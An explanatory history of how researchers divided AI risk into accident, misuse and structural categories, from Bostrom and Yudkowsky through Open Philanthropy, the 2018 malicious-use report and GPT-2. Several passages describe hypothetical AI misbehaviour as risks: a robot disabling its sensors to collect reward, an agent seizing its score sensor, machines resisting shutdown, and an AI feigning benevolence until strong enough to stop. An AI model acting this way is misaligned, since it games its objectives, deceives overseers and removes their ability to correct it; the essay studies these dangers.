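# Accident, misuse and structural risk: how researchers divided the dangers of AI, and what followed

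## What do accident risk, misuse risk and structural risk mean?

Researchers divide the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into accident risk, misuse risk and structural risk. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits a pedestrian. Misuse is harm from a person or organisation that uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, such as a fraudster who fakes a video of a company's chief executive. Structural risk is the risk of harm that comes about even though the system works as designed and nobody means ill, because competition, politics or economic pressure pushes people towards a bad outcome. For example, AI could make it easier to track nuclear submarines, and nervous governments could then become quicker to fire first in a crisis.

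Sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse was already a prevailing approach when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. The history of these categories raises three questions. Why did researchers who feared an AI catastrophe begin with accidents? Which dangers did they leave out by doing so? Did the categories change what anybody funded, studied or regulated, or did they mostly supply names for work already under way?

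### The combustion engine as an example

The differences are easier to see in an older technology, the combustion engine. In *AI Governance*, an essay on the aims of the field, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) lists four harms that arose from the engine: urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. He observes that it is hard to blame any one person or group for them. All four are structural, but two everyday cases extend the comparison to accidents and misuse.

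If a car's brakes fail on a hill and the car hits a cyclist, the crash is an accident. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer wanted it, and an investigator would look for the part that broke, then for the engineer or mechanic who could have caught the fault. A driver who steers a car with working brakes into a crowd on purpose is misusing it. Better brakes would have saved nobody, so the useful questions are about the driver: what he wanted, how he got hold of a car, and whether bollards could have kept him off the pavement.

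Climate change fits neither description. Engines burn fuel as their makers and owners intend, and a commuter starts her car to get to work. If she sold it, the effect on the climate would be too small to measure. Urban sprawl also reinforces itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe used car-dependent American cities to illustrate how a technology gathers momentum: once people have built a spread-out city, it is hard to give it a dense centre for pedestrians. A household that would rather walk then has to buy a car, which strengthens the case for building more roads.

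Blitzkrieg and bombers belong on the list even though the generals who planned invasions and air raids meant harm, because no general chose the wider situation. Engines had made fast attacks more effective, and every army had to adopt engines or fall behind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces people to take them. A war can therefore involve both deliberate harm and structural pressure, and the same will be true of many harms from AI.

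### Intent, the causal chain and prevention

The categories differ most obviously in intent. In the clearest cases of misuse, someone wants the harm, whereas accidents and structural harms happen without anyone wanting them.

Definitions of misuse differ on whether the developer's intent matters. Under Dafoe's ethical definition, a government that buys AI surveillance to persecute a minority misuses AI, even if the vendor built the product for that purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly, as harm that a user brings about against the developer's intent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most non-physical tasks.) Under this definition, the surveillance case is not misuse if the vendor approves of it. The narrower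 definition may suit a developer deciding what to block, but the ethical one is better for comparing the work of companies, governments and funders because it does not depend on what a company wants.

Accidents and structural harms are both unintended, so Dafoe distinguishes them by their place in the causal chain. With accidents, as with misuse, analysts can usually identify a chance to prevent the harm shortly before it happened. A mechanic could have inspected the brakes before a car crash, a developer could have tested a model more carefully before releasing it, or a company could have refused an attacker access. The causes of a structural harm lie further back, and many people contribute to them. An engineer could not have prevented climate change, for example, by stepping in just before it happened.

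A practical test is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if one person or system involved had behaved differently. Shah and colleagues build this test into their definition of structural risks. They define them as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A more careful mechanic would have saved the cyclist, and revoking the driver's licence might have saved the crowd, but one fewer commuter would leave the climate unchanged.

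Few real cases fully meet this test. A large country can tax petrol, and the head of an oil company has more influence over emissions than a commuter does. Dafoe allows for this by claiming only that it is "harder to see a single agent" whose behaviour one could change. The line between an accident and a structural harm depends on how many people would have had to act differently, and how far back.

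What makes a situation structurally dangerous? Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides for a talk, names eight sources of structural risk:

- harms and benefits that spread over many people
- high uncertainty
- a problem that changes fast
- achievements that nobody can reverse
- unclear responsibility
- technology that is widely available and has both peaceful and harmful uses
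- highly technical subject matter
- competitive incentives

Several of these apply unchanged to the engine. Exhaust gases spread their harm over everyone, no driver is responsible for the total, and a carmaker that gives up speed for lower emissions may lose customers to one that does not. But the list mixes competitive incentives, which push people towards harmful choices, with uncertainty and technical difficulty, which mostly make it harder for institutions to notice and stop those choices.

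The word "structural" is also ambiguous. It can name a class of harms, as in Shah and colleagues' definition, or a way of examining any harm. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a jointly written forum post, Whittlestone recommends the second usage, called a structural perspective. If the manufacturer in the example of the failed brakes had cut its testing short because a rival was about to launch a similar car, the crash would still be an accident. But someone taking a structural perspective would look beyond the broken part to the pressure on the manufacturer, and might conclude that compulsory brake tests for every carmaker would save more lives than a better engineer at one of them.

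The choice between these usages matters to anyone dividing up money or effort. One can ask what share of the total danger is structural if structural risk is a class. But if it is a perspective, that question has no answer, as Whittlestone and her co-author point out, because one can examine every risk structurally. One can still ask how far incentives contributed to a particular risk, and how much changing those incentives would reduce it.

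### Why a misaligned agent counts as an accident

The hardest case for a newcomer to understand is an AI system that does harm in pursuit of a goal. In AI research, an agent is a system that takes actions towards some objective. Saying that an agent has goals summarises what its behaviour tends to bring about, and does not imply that it is conscious. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, defines the alignment problem as the problem of constructing AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the people they act for. A misaligned agent pursues something else. Dafoe compares this to the old political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control, for which societies have only patchy solutions that sometimes fail.

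Harm caused by a misaligned agent can count as an accident even if the agent acts purposefully, because the outcome is judged against what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had a certain objective or task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for achieving an office free of mess. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, and collect the reward without cleaning anything.

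The fault in this robot lies in the gap between its objective function, which is the formula its designers wrote to measure success, and what they had in mind when they wrote it. No part has broken, and the robot scores well on the formula. More training would not help, because a better learner would exploit the gap more thoroughly. Amodei and colleagues point out that a wrong objective can lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

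The same gap could be catastrophic if the cleaning robot were a superintelligence, an AI agent far more capable than any human being. Amodei and colleagues mention this as the extreme scenario in public discussion of accidents, although they prefer to work on problems in existing systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined the scenario at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, describes the book's main subject as "a particular kind of accident risk". The term "accident" therefore came to cover both a car misreading a junction and a machine taking power from humanity.

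Some researchers dislike the term "accident", partly because it covers so much. Shah and colleagues divide accidents into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works well against mistakes. Against misalignment, they propose treating the AI system somewhat as a security team treats an employee it cannot trust, by monitoring it and limiting its access.

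### Existential risk and AI governance

Dafoe, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential risks as risks of human extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term describes how bad an outcome would be, while accident, misuse and structural risk describe how it would come about. Most accidents are far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, and the chance from all causes together at 1 in 6. These numbers are one philosopher's judgement and no experiment could confirm them, but they show how prominent misaligned agents were in the thinking of people who worked on existential risk.

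*AI Governance*, a research agenda (Dafoe, 2018), lists three sources of catastrophic risk besides AI that is not fully aligned with human values. First, rulers could use AI for surveillance and manipulation, making a totalitarian state very hard to overthrow. This is at least partly misuse. Second, AI could give one great power such an advantage in striking first that it is tempted to start a war. Third, competition could make people gradually give up whatever they value that does not help them compete. The last two risks are largely structural.

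Such an analysis can include causes that raise the danger indirectly. Dafoe's 2020 essay calls these "existential risk factors", a term borrowed from Ord, and compares them to smoking, since investing in policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. A decline in democracies' ability to deliberate is one such factor. It would not kill anyone directly, but it could leave democracies less able to handle advanced AI.

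AI governance consists of the norms, policies, institutions and laws by which people make decisions about AI, and the research on them. It includes companies' rules for releasing models as well as government action. Dafoe's 2018 agenda distinguishes it from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build the systems. The two overlap in the problem of racing, where each developer has reason to give up safety for speed. Safety measures plausibly take time and resources, so a laboratory in a close race is more likely to skip them and build a misaligned system. Any harm that system caused would still be an accident, but the race would be a structural cause of it.

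### The main institutions

Much of this vocabulary passed through a few organisations. Bostrom and others studied extreme risks at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the University of Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, began inside the institute. Dafoe was GovAI's founding director and later moved to Google DeepMind, where he is one of many co-authors on the paper by Shah and colleagues.

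The funder was Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also introduced the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

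Its interest in the subject became a major commitment in 2016, when its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced "a larger 'bet'" on AI risk than on any of the organisation's other focus areas, though not necessarily more money, in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

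## Where did the division between accidents and misuse come from?

No single author proposed dividing the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Writers on existential risk were already separating accidental catastrophes from deliberate ones around 2000, when AI was one of several future technologies that worried them. Open Philanthropy applied this distinction to AI in 2015, although most detailed arguments at the time were about accidents. Misuse began to receive more attention in 2018, when 26 researchers published a long report on it.

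### Accidental and deliberate extinction

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop further, perhaps because they have used up the coal and oil that a new industrial civilisation would need. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. A whimper is a slow and irreversible loss of the things people value.

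These groups describe outcomes. Only the definition of a bang includes the contrast between accident and intent. A bang results from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction".

Bostrom developed the contrast most fully for molecular nanotechnology, which might one day produce robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Someone could release them deliberately to destroy the biosphere, or they could escape by accident. He ranked deliberate release first and accidental release sixth in a list that runs roughly from the most to the least probable cause of extinction, because engineers can do a great deal to guard against accidents. For example, they could make the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature, so that any that escaped would starve. This precaution would not stop someone who built robots to destroy the world.

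He also doubted that the distinction would hold in practice. Nuclear engineers could in principle have built only peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. But the same technology also led to weapons and an arms race, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a risk of accidental war. Bostrom thought that military demand could make nanotechnology dangerous in a similar way. An accident could even begin with a deliberate decision, if a government made its own weapons risky so that an opponent would fear a disaster that neither side fully controls.

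A badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth on the list of bangs. Bostrom imagines people asking it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He attributes the disaster to its makers, who gave it the wrong goals by mistake. He does not call it an accident, but nobody in the story wants to destroy anything, so the destruction can hardly be deliberate.

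Superintelligence also appears twice among the shrieks. In one entry it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and in the next a small group controls it and imposes its own values on the world. Under the later division, the faulty goals would count as an accident whatever the outcome, and the small group's takeover would most naturally count as misuse. Bostrom's paper therefore includes examples of both categories, but he used them to answer a different question.

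### "Error or terror"

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) credits the astronomer Martin Rees with a catchier version of the same contrast, "by error or by terror". Price uses the phrase when discussing deadly designer bacteria. The words "error" and "terror" also appear in the subtitle of the American edition of Rees's 2003 book on threats to humanity.

Biologists have built the distinction between accidents and misuse into their institutions. Biosafety means preventing pathogens from accidentally infecting laboratory staff or escaping, while biosecurity means keeping them away from people who would steal them or release them on purpose. Some measures, such as locked doors, serve both aims, but others, such as better ventilation hoods, reduce accidents without preventing theft.

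AI researchers may have taken their division from Rees or from biology, but no document here establishes it. Bostrom cannot have taken his from Rees's book, which came out a year after his paper. When he judged accidental misuse of nanotechnology a smaller concern than malicious misuse, he cited earlier writing on nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview introduces its two categories without crediting anyone. The ideas do appear close together in Price's essay, which mentions "error or terror" and AI accidents within a few pages. Price was then founding a research centre with Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Still, people have distinguished accidents from malice for as long as they have had courts, so several groups could easily have arrived at the same two headings independently.

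### How "accident" came to describe AI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the word early on for something close to what researchers now call misalignment. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) expected programmers to stop writing procedures step by step and instead convey their wishes through gestures and examples. Large "intention-understanding programs" would then write the code.

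Minsky thought that anyone who lets a servant choose how to achieve a goal is exposed to "accidents and incidents", and that the danger grows with the range of possible methods. People might discover too late that the servant had misinterpreted their goals. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. He added that people's goals are ambiguous to begin with, so a clearer way of stating them would not remove the problem.

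Minsky thought the greatest risk came from goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves more powerful. With such machines it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours. He uses "accident" here for the designer's mistake, but in the earlier passage for the resulting harm. According to a note in the online text of the afterword, Minsky revised it considerably, so some of this wording may be later than 1984. Bostrom's passage on superintelligence does not use this wording.

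By the early 2010s people who worried about AI were using "accident" in conversation. In a 2012 University of Cambridge announcement of the new research centre, Price recalled that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price told the story again in his essay a few months later, setting it in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. In this version, the chance of dying from an AI accident was only as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Both versions are Price's memory of a remark, so neither is good evidence of how Tallinn estimated the risk.

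Price's remarks are evidence of what "accident" meant in this circle, since he already uses it for harm caused by a misaligned agent. He writes that people who worry about AI often expect the main threat to come from accidents with "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals that take over resources people depend on. His example is an automated IKEA furniture factory. Nobody means harm, but the factory could increase its output enormously by using things that humans need to survive.

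Open Philanthropy's staff knew some of the same people. According to an overview that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in August 2015, GiveWell had spoken with Tallinn in 2011, the year of the taxi ride. The overview's summary makes essentially the same two-way division that researchers used later, between "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". Its example of misuse is AI used as a weapon or a tool of social control, and its example of an accident is a very powerful agent with values misaligned with humanity's interests.

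The overview's discussion of accidents relies heavily on Bostrom. One of its examples, from his 2014 book, is a machine that converts the solar system into computing material to evaluate a famous mathematical conjecture. Bostrom had told the same story in his 2002 paper without specifying the problem. Coefficient Giving distinguishes this danger from the one in Minsky's folk tales, because the machine may have understood what its makers wanted.

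Misuse received less attention. The overview covers it under the heading "Peace, security, and privacy", with examples that include mass surveillance, cyberattacks and automated military strategy. Coefficient Giving observed that such scenarios had not been a major focus for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, the organisations most active on AI risk, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, but thought them potentially as important as loss of control. Even then, the two labels did not fit every danger. For example, the heading includes the risk that a country upsets nuclear deterrence merely because it expects a rival to make advances in AI, which is hard to describe as misuse by anyone.

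The word "accident" later spread to policy work, sometimes with a more ordinary meaning. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents*, a brief for policymakers, that fragile machine-learning systems could fail unpredictably in cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons.

### How misuse became a subject of its own

Officials had raised the malicious use of AI before 2018, for example in a congressional hearing and in a report for the Department of Homeland Security, and specialists had studied particular cases such as the subversion of autonomous weapons, but no one had given an account of the whole subject. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) tried to do so in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The paper's 26 authors came from 14 institutions,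 including the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (founded by Price, Rees and Tallinn), OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group.

They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. This limit excluded superintelligence and made it easier to talk to people who worked on present-day crime and war.

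Their main argument is economic, and the clearest example is email fraud. An ordinary phishing message goes to many people and fools very few. A spear-phishing message, tailored to one victim, works better, but someone has to choose the target, research that person's contacts and write something believable. Criminals therefore have to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few people well. If AI can do the research and writing, they can attack many people well. More people can carry out attacks, each of them can attack more often, and victims who were not previously worth the effort become worth it. A criminal might not need to speak the victim's language.

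Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change people's willingness to attack as well as their ability. An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon does not have to be present or look at the victim, and is harder to trace. They also expected AI systems to become targets, because attackers can exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread it, even though any human driver would recognise it.

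"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers hacking and fraud, such as an automated search for software flaws or a synthetic voice that impersonates someone. Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and vehicles. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. The paper described these political threats as most serious in authoritarian states, but said democracies might also find it harder to sustain truthful public debate.

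In one of their invented scenarios, an assassin buys an office-cleaning robot with cash and hides a bomb inside. The robot follows a ministry's own cleaning robots into the building, sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues had imagined two years earlier needed a better objective, but this one already does what its owner wants, and making it follow those wishes more faithfully would only make it a more effective weapon.

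The authors made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work can serve harmful ends, let this influence what they study, and contact the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should import good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
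- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

The second was the most awkward for AI researchers, many of whom published their code along with their papers. Other groups could often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues wanted the field to explore alternatives to openness, though they did not call for an end to it. The alternatives included assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern, and licences under which people would use a system through a central provider.

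They also explicitly distinguished AI safety research, which they said concentrates on unintended harms, from their own subject, the intentional use of AI to cause outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view. Defining harm from the victim's point of view allowed them to include surveillance by a government that considers it legitimate. They set aside harms from interactions among people without malicious intent, such as a race in which competing groups neglect safety, although they called these threats "real, important, and urgent".

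The vocabulary had still not settled. Brundage and colleagues describe algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, much as Bostrom had written of the "accidental misuse" of nanotechnology. Accidents and misuse also called for some of the same research. Brundage and colleagues list flaws in the design of a system's goals among the weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, and they cite the paper on accidents by Amodei and colleagues. The division was partly the work of a few people who were interested in both sides of it. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy on its 2015 overview and helped to write both the 2016 paper on accidents and the 2018 report on misuse.

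### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold a model

A year after the report appeared, OpenAI put the idea of holding back research into practice. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write its own passages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size, saying it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and automated phishing. These all fall within the digital and political domains of the 2018 report.

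This was the first prominent case of a laboratory withholding a language model because of what other people might do with it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. Some researchers objected that it exaggerated the danger and made the results harder to check. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates had published their own reproduction of the full model in August.

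The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 could mean that the original fear was excessive, that the delay gave others time to prepare, or that people misused the model without anyone noticing. There was no immediate release of the same model to compare with the delayed one. The reproduction is more informative, because it suggests that withholding a model delays outsiders by only months if they can afford to train a copy. The method would therefore work better for models that cost far more to build.

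In 2020 OpenAI offered the much larger GPT-3 through an online service that it controlled, partly, it said, so that it could respond to misuse. This kind of central access resembles an option in the 2018 report. Several people who helped write that report, including Jack Clark, Amodei and later Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI, so the idea could easily have reached the company through them. But an online service also let OpenAI charge for access, so it would have had a motive to build one even if nobody had written about misuse.

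### The division by early 2019

The two-way division predates GPT-2. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it prevailing on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced the model. They pointed to introductory discussions of AI and to comments by scholars and journalists. DeepMind's ethics unit, set up in 2017, had also grouped AI risk under misuse and unintended consequences.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had some reason to make the division sound well entrenched, because they were about to criticise it, and they had not counted how often people used it. But Dafoe had written the 2018 report with 25 others and knew the field from the inside, and the two could describe a difference in working habits as well as in words. People who studied misuse looked to experts in biotechnology and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and had begun to discuss review before publication. People who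 studied accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers, and worked on making systems easier to interpret and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

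## Why did early safety work concentrate on accidents from misaligned agents?

When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were concentrating on misaligned agents and had paid much less attention to misuse. Four explanations are plausible. People at these institutes argued that a misaligned agent could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, which became an important funder, thought technical work on accidents was ready to start. Machine-learning researchers were more likely to join if given problems they recognised. And the word "accident" sounded less like science fiction than "existential risk".

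These explanations are compatible. Only the argument is old enough to explain how the focus began, but the others help explain why it grew and lasted.

### From a slightly wrong goal to catastrophe

The argument comes mainly from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). It starts from the difficulty of stating a goal. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) point out that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by introspection. Someone who hires a gardener to get rid of moles does not have to say that the lawn should survive, because the gardener already knows. A programmer would have to specify in the machine's goal that it must protect the lawn and everything else it could harm, and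 would probably forget something.

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He wrote that designers could fail by choosing the wrong target or by wrongly assuming that a system that works in one setting will work in another. Either mistake can leave a machine pursuing something slightly different from what its designers wanted.

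Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on a very intelligent machine to correct a mistake in the goal it was given. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of it could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. It might understand that its makers had wanted something else, but this knowledge would change its behaviour only if it had some goal that involved pleasing them.

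The thesis is about which goals are possible, not how likely any of them is. Bostrom separately and more tentatively claims that simple goals are probably easier to build into a machine than human values. The possibility is fairly easy to accept. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

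A machine that counts sand sounds harmless. Bostrom's next step, the "instrumental convergence thesis", explains why it might not be. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal:

- continuing to operate
- keeping the same final goal
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death.

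Limiting the goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure it counted correctly. Checking again might raise this to 99.99 per cent. If checking has no downside for the agent and no other action would do more for its goal, it should check again even for this tiny gain. It should also keep acquiring materials and computers for further checks. A designer could prevent this by penalising each check, but would have to foresee the problem.

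A misaligned agent could endanger people because they need some of the same resources. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine superintelligent machines harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If the machines had a use for this energy that served their goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive, even if the machines didn't hate them. Bostrom adds that people might threaten a machine's plans, for example by trying to turn it off, which would give it a reason to remove them.

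Testing a machine while it is weak gives developers poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Yudkowsky and colleagues think an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years because that was the best way to get more digits, then stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying humanity.

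### Why the first developer's competence mattered so much

The reason to worry about one developer more than the rest comes from a further premise, that capability could rise suddenly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to improve itself would find still more improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues describe two opposing pressures on its speed. Each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find.

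They expected the first pressure to be stronger for a time. They thought the main obstacle to powerful AI was software, while hardware kept getting cheaper. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough computers to run many copies of it at high speed. The program could then become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. Bostrom adds that the first superintelligence might gain an advantage decisive enough to shape the whole future according to its own goals.

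Engineers usually learn from disasters. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later designs took account of it. A sudden rise in AI capability would remove the chance to learn this way, because the first superintelligence would already be too powerful for a regulator, rival company or army to correct. The outcome would depend on whether its developers had worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals.

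By the same reasoning, the developers' intentions matter less than one might expect. A charity that programmed the wrong goal would cause the same catastrophe as a careless company, and a would-be dictator could not use the machine to take power if it did not do what he wanted. Misuse on the largest scale requires control of the machine, and according to this argument, nobody yet knows how to control it.

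Yudkowsky and colleagues considered restricting the technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000. They thought the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it would give would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The Singularity Institute therefore promoted "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motivations that remain stable as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. A machine with the right goals should likewise refuse to rewrite them.

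Yudkowsky and colleagues present Friendly AI as the conclusion of their reasoning, which is good evidence that the argument shaped at least one organisation's programme. But they were also writing to attract collaborators to an institute that specialised in Friendly AI, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion. They also wanted to start research on avoiding an arms race won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed, but they listed this under institutional improvements and kept Friendly AI as their main approach.

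The sudden rise was the most vulnerable premise, and people disputed it early. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their long argument over it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden take-off). Robin Hanson, an economist, expected progress to be more gradual and to come from many contributors. If he was right, developers would make their early mistakes while other people could still respond, and laws, customers and competitors would have more influence on the result. An agent with the wrong goal would still be dangerous, but the outcome would no longer depend only on one team's skill.

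### Karnofsky's reasons for funding work on accidents

By 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was considering whether to fund a much larger field. In a post for the organisation that May, Karnofsky sorted the dangers of transformative AI into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks". He thought, with moderate confidence, that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of such AI arriving within 20 years, and he was much surer that the chance was at least 1 per cent.

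Karnofsky considered misuse a serious danger because AI might speed up the invention of other powerful technologies, which authoritarian rulers or terrorists could then use. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and said some of it could be permanent. But he said misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

His account of accidents resembles Bostrom's, though he relates it more closely to machine learning. His example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by choosing whatever moves increased its score. A much more capable successor that could act outside the game might find it easier to take control of the sensor that reports its score, set it to the maximum, and stop anyone from switching it off or changing it back. The successor might discover this method only after gathering a lot of data about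 the real world, so it could pass its tests and become dangerous later.

Karnofsky's impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the risk mattered because so much was at stake. He also thought institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough care. In his post, he therefore treats racing as something that makes accidents more likely rather than as a separate category of risk.

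The "other risks" arise from widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. The main example is automation, which could put people out of work and increase inequality. Karnofsky gave three reasons for being less likely to focus on such risks:

- They would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond.
- The potential damage was less extreme, and in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
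- They were somewhat less neglected.

All three reasons make sense for unemployment. They would be much weaker reasons to set aside a nuclear crisis made worse by AI, which could develop in hours and leave nobody able to repair the damage. Karnofsky does not discuss that kind of danger under this heading, so it would be unfair to say he considered structural risk in general and rejected it. He called his ranking tentative and said it could easily change.

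Early safety work started with accidents rather than misuse mainly because people saw more that they could usefully do about accidents. Karnofsky had once expected transformative AI to differ so much from existing systems that early technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because he came to think it might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers convinced him that some problems were worth working on whatever the date. He had only a preliminary sense that useful work could be done on misuse and policy.

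Karnofsky also feared that funding work on misuse could backfire. People with grants to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead governments to regulate too early. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. It could also turn researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject.

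He still planned grants for independent analysis of strategy, policy and misuse. He thought premature regulation was already a risk, and was interested in supporting institutions that could analyse whether and when governments should intervene. He also argued that technical work on accidents could help indirectly. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn their attention to misuse, and if the problems proved hard, starting on them early would have been especially valuable.

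The post is strong evidence of how one influential funder reasoned, because Karnofsky wrote it before making most of the commitment and listed his doubts along with his conclusions. He and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and spoken to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk. Karnofsky also worried about living in an "echo chamber" with his closest technical advisers. He described three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, as close friends, and all three were about to publish a paper on accidents.

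### Problems for machine-learning researchers

The paper was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three others. Google announced it on 22 June 2016, and Open Philanthropy added a link to it in Karnofsky's post two days later. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to base concerns on real machine-learning research.

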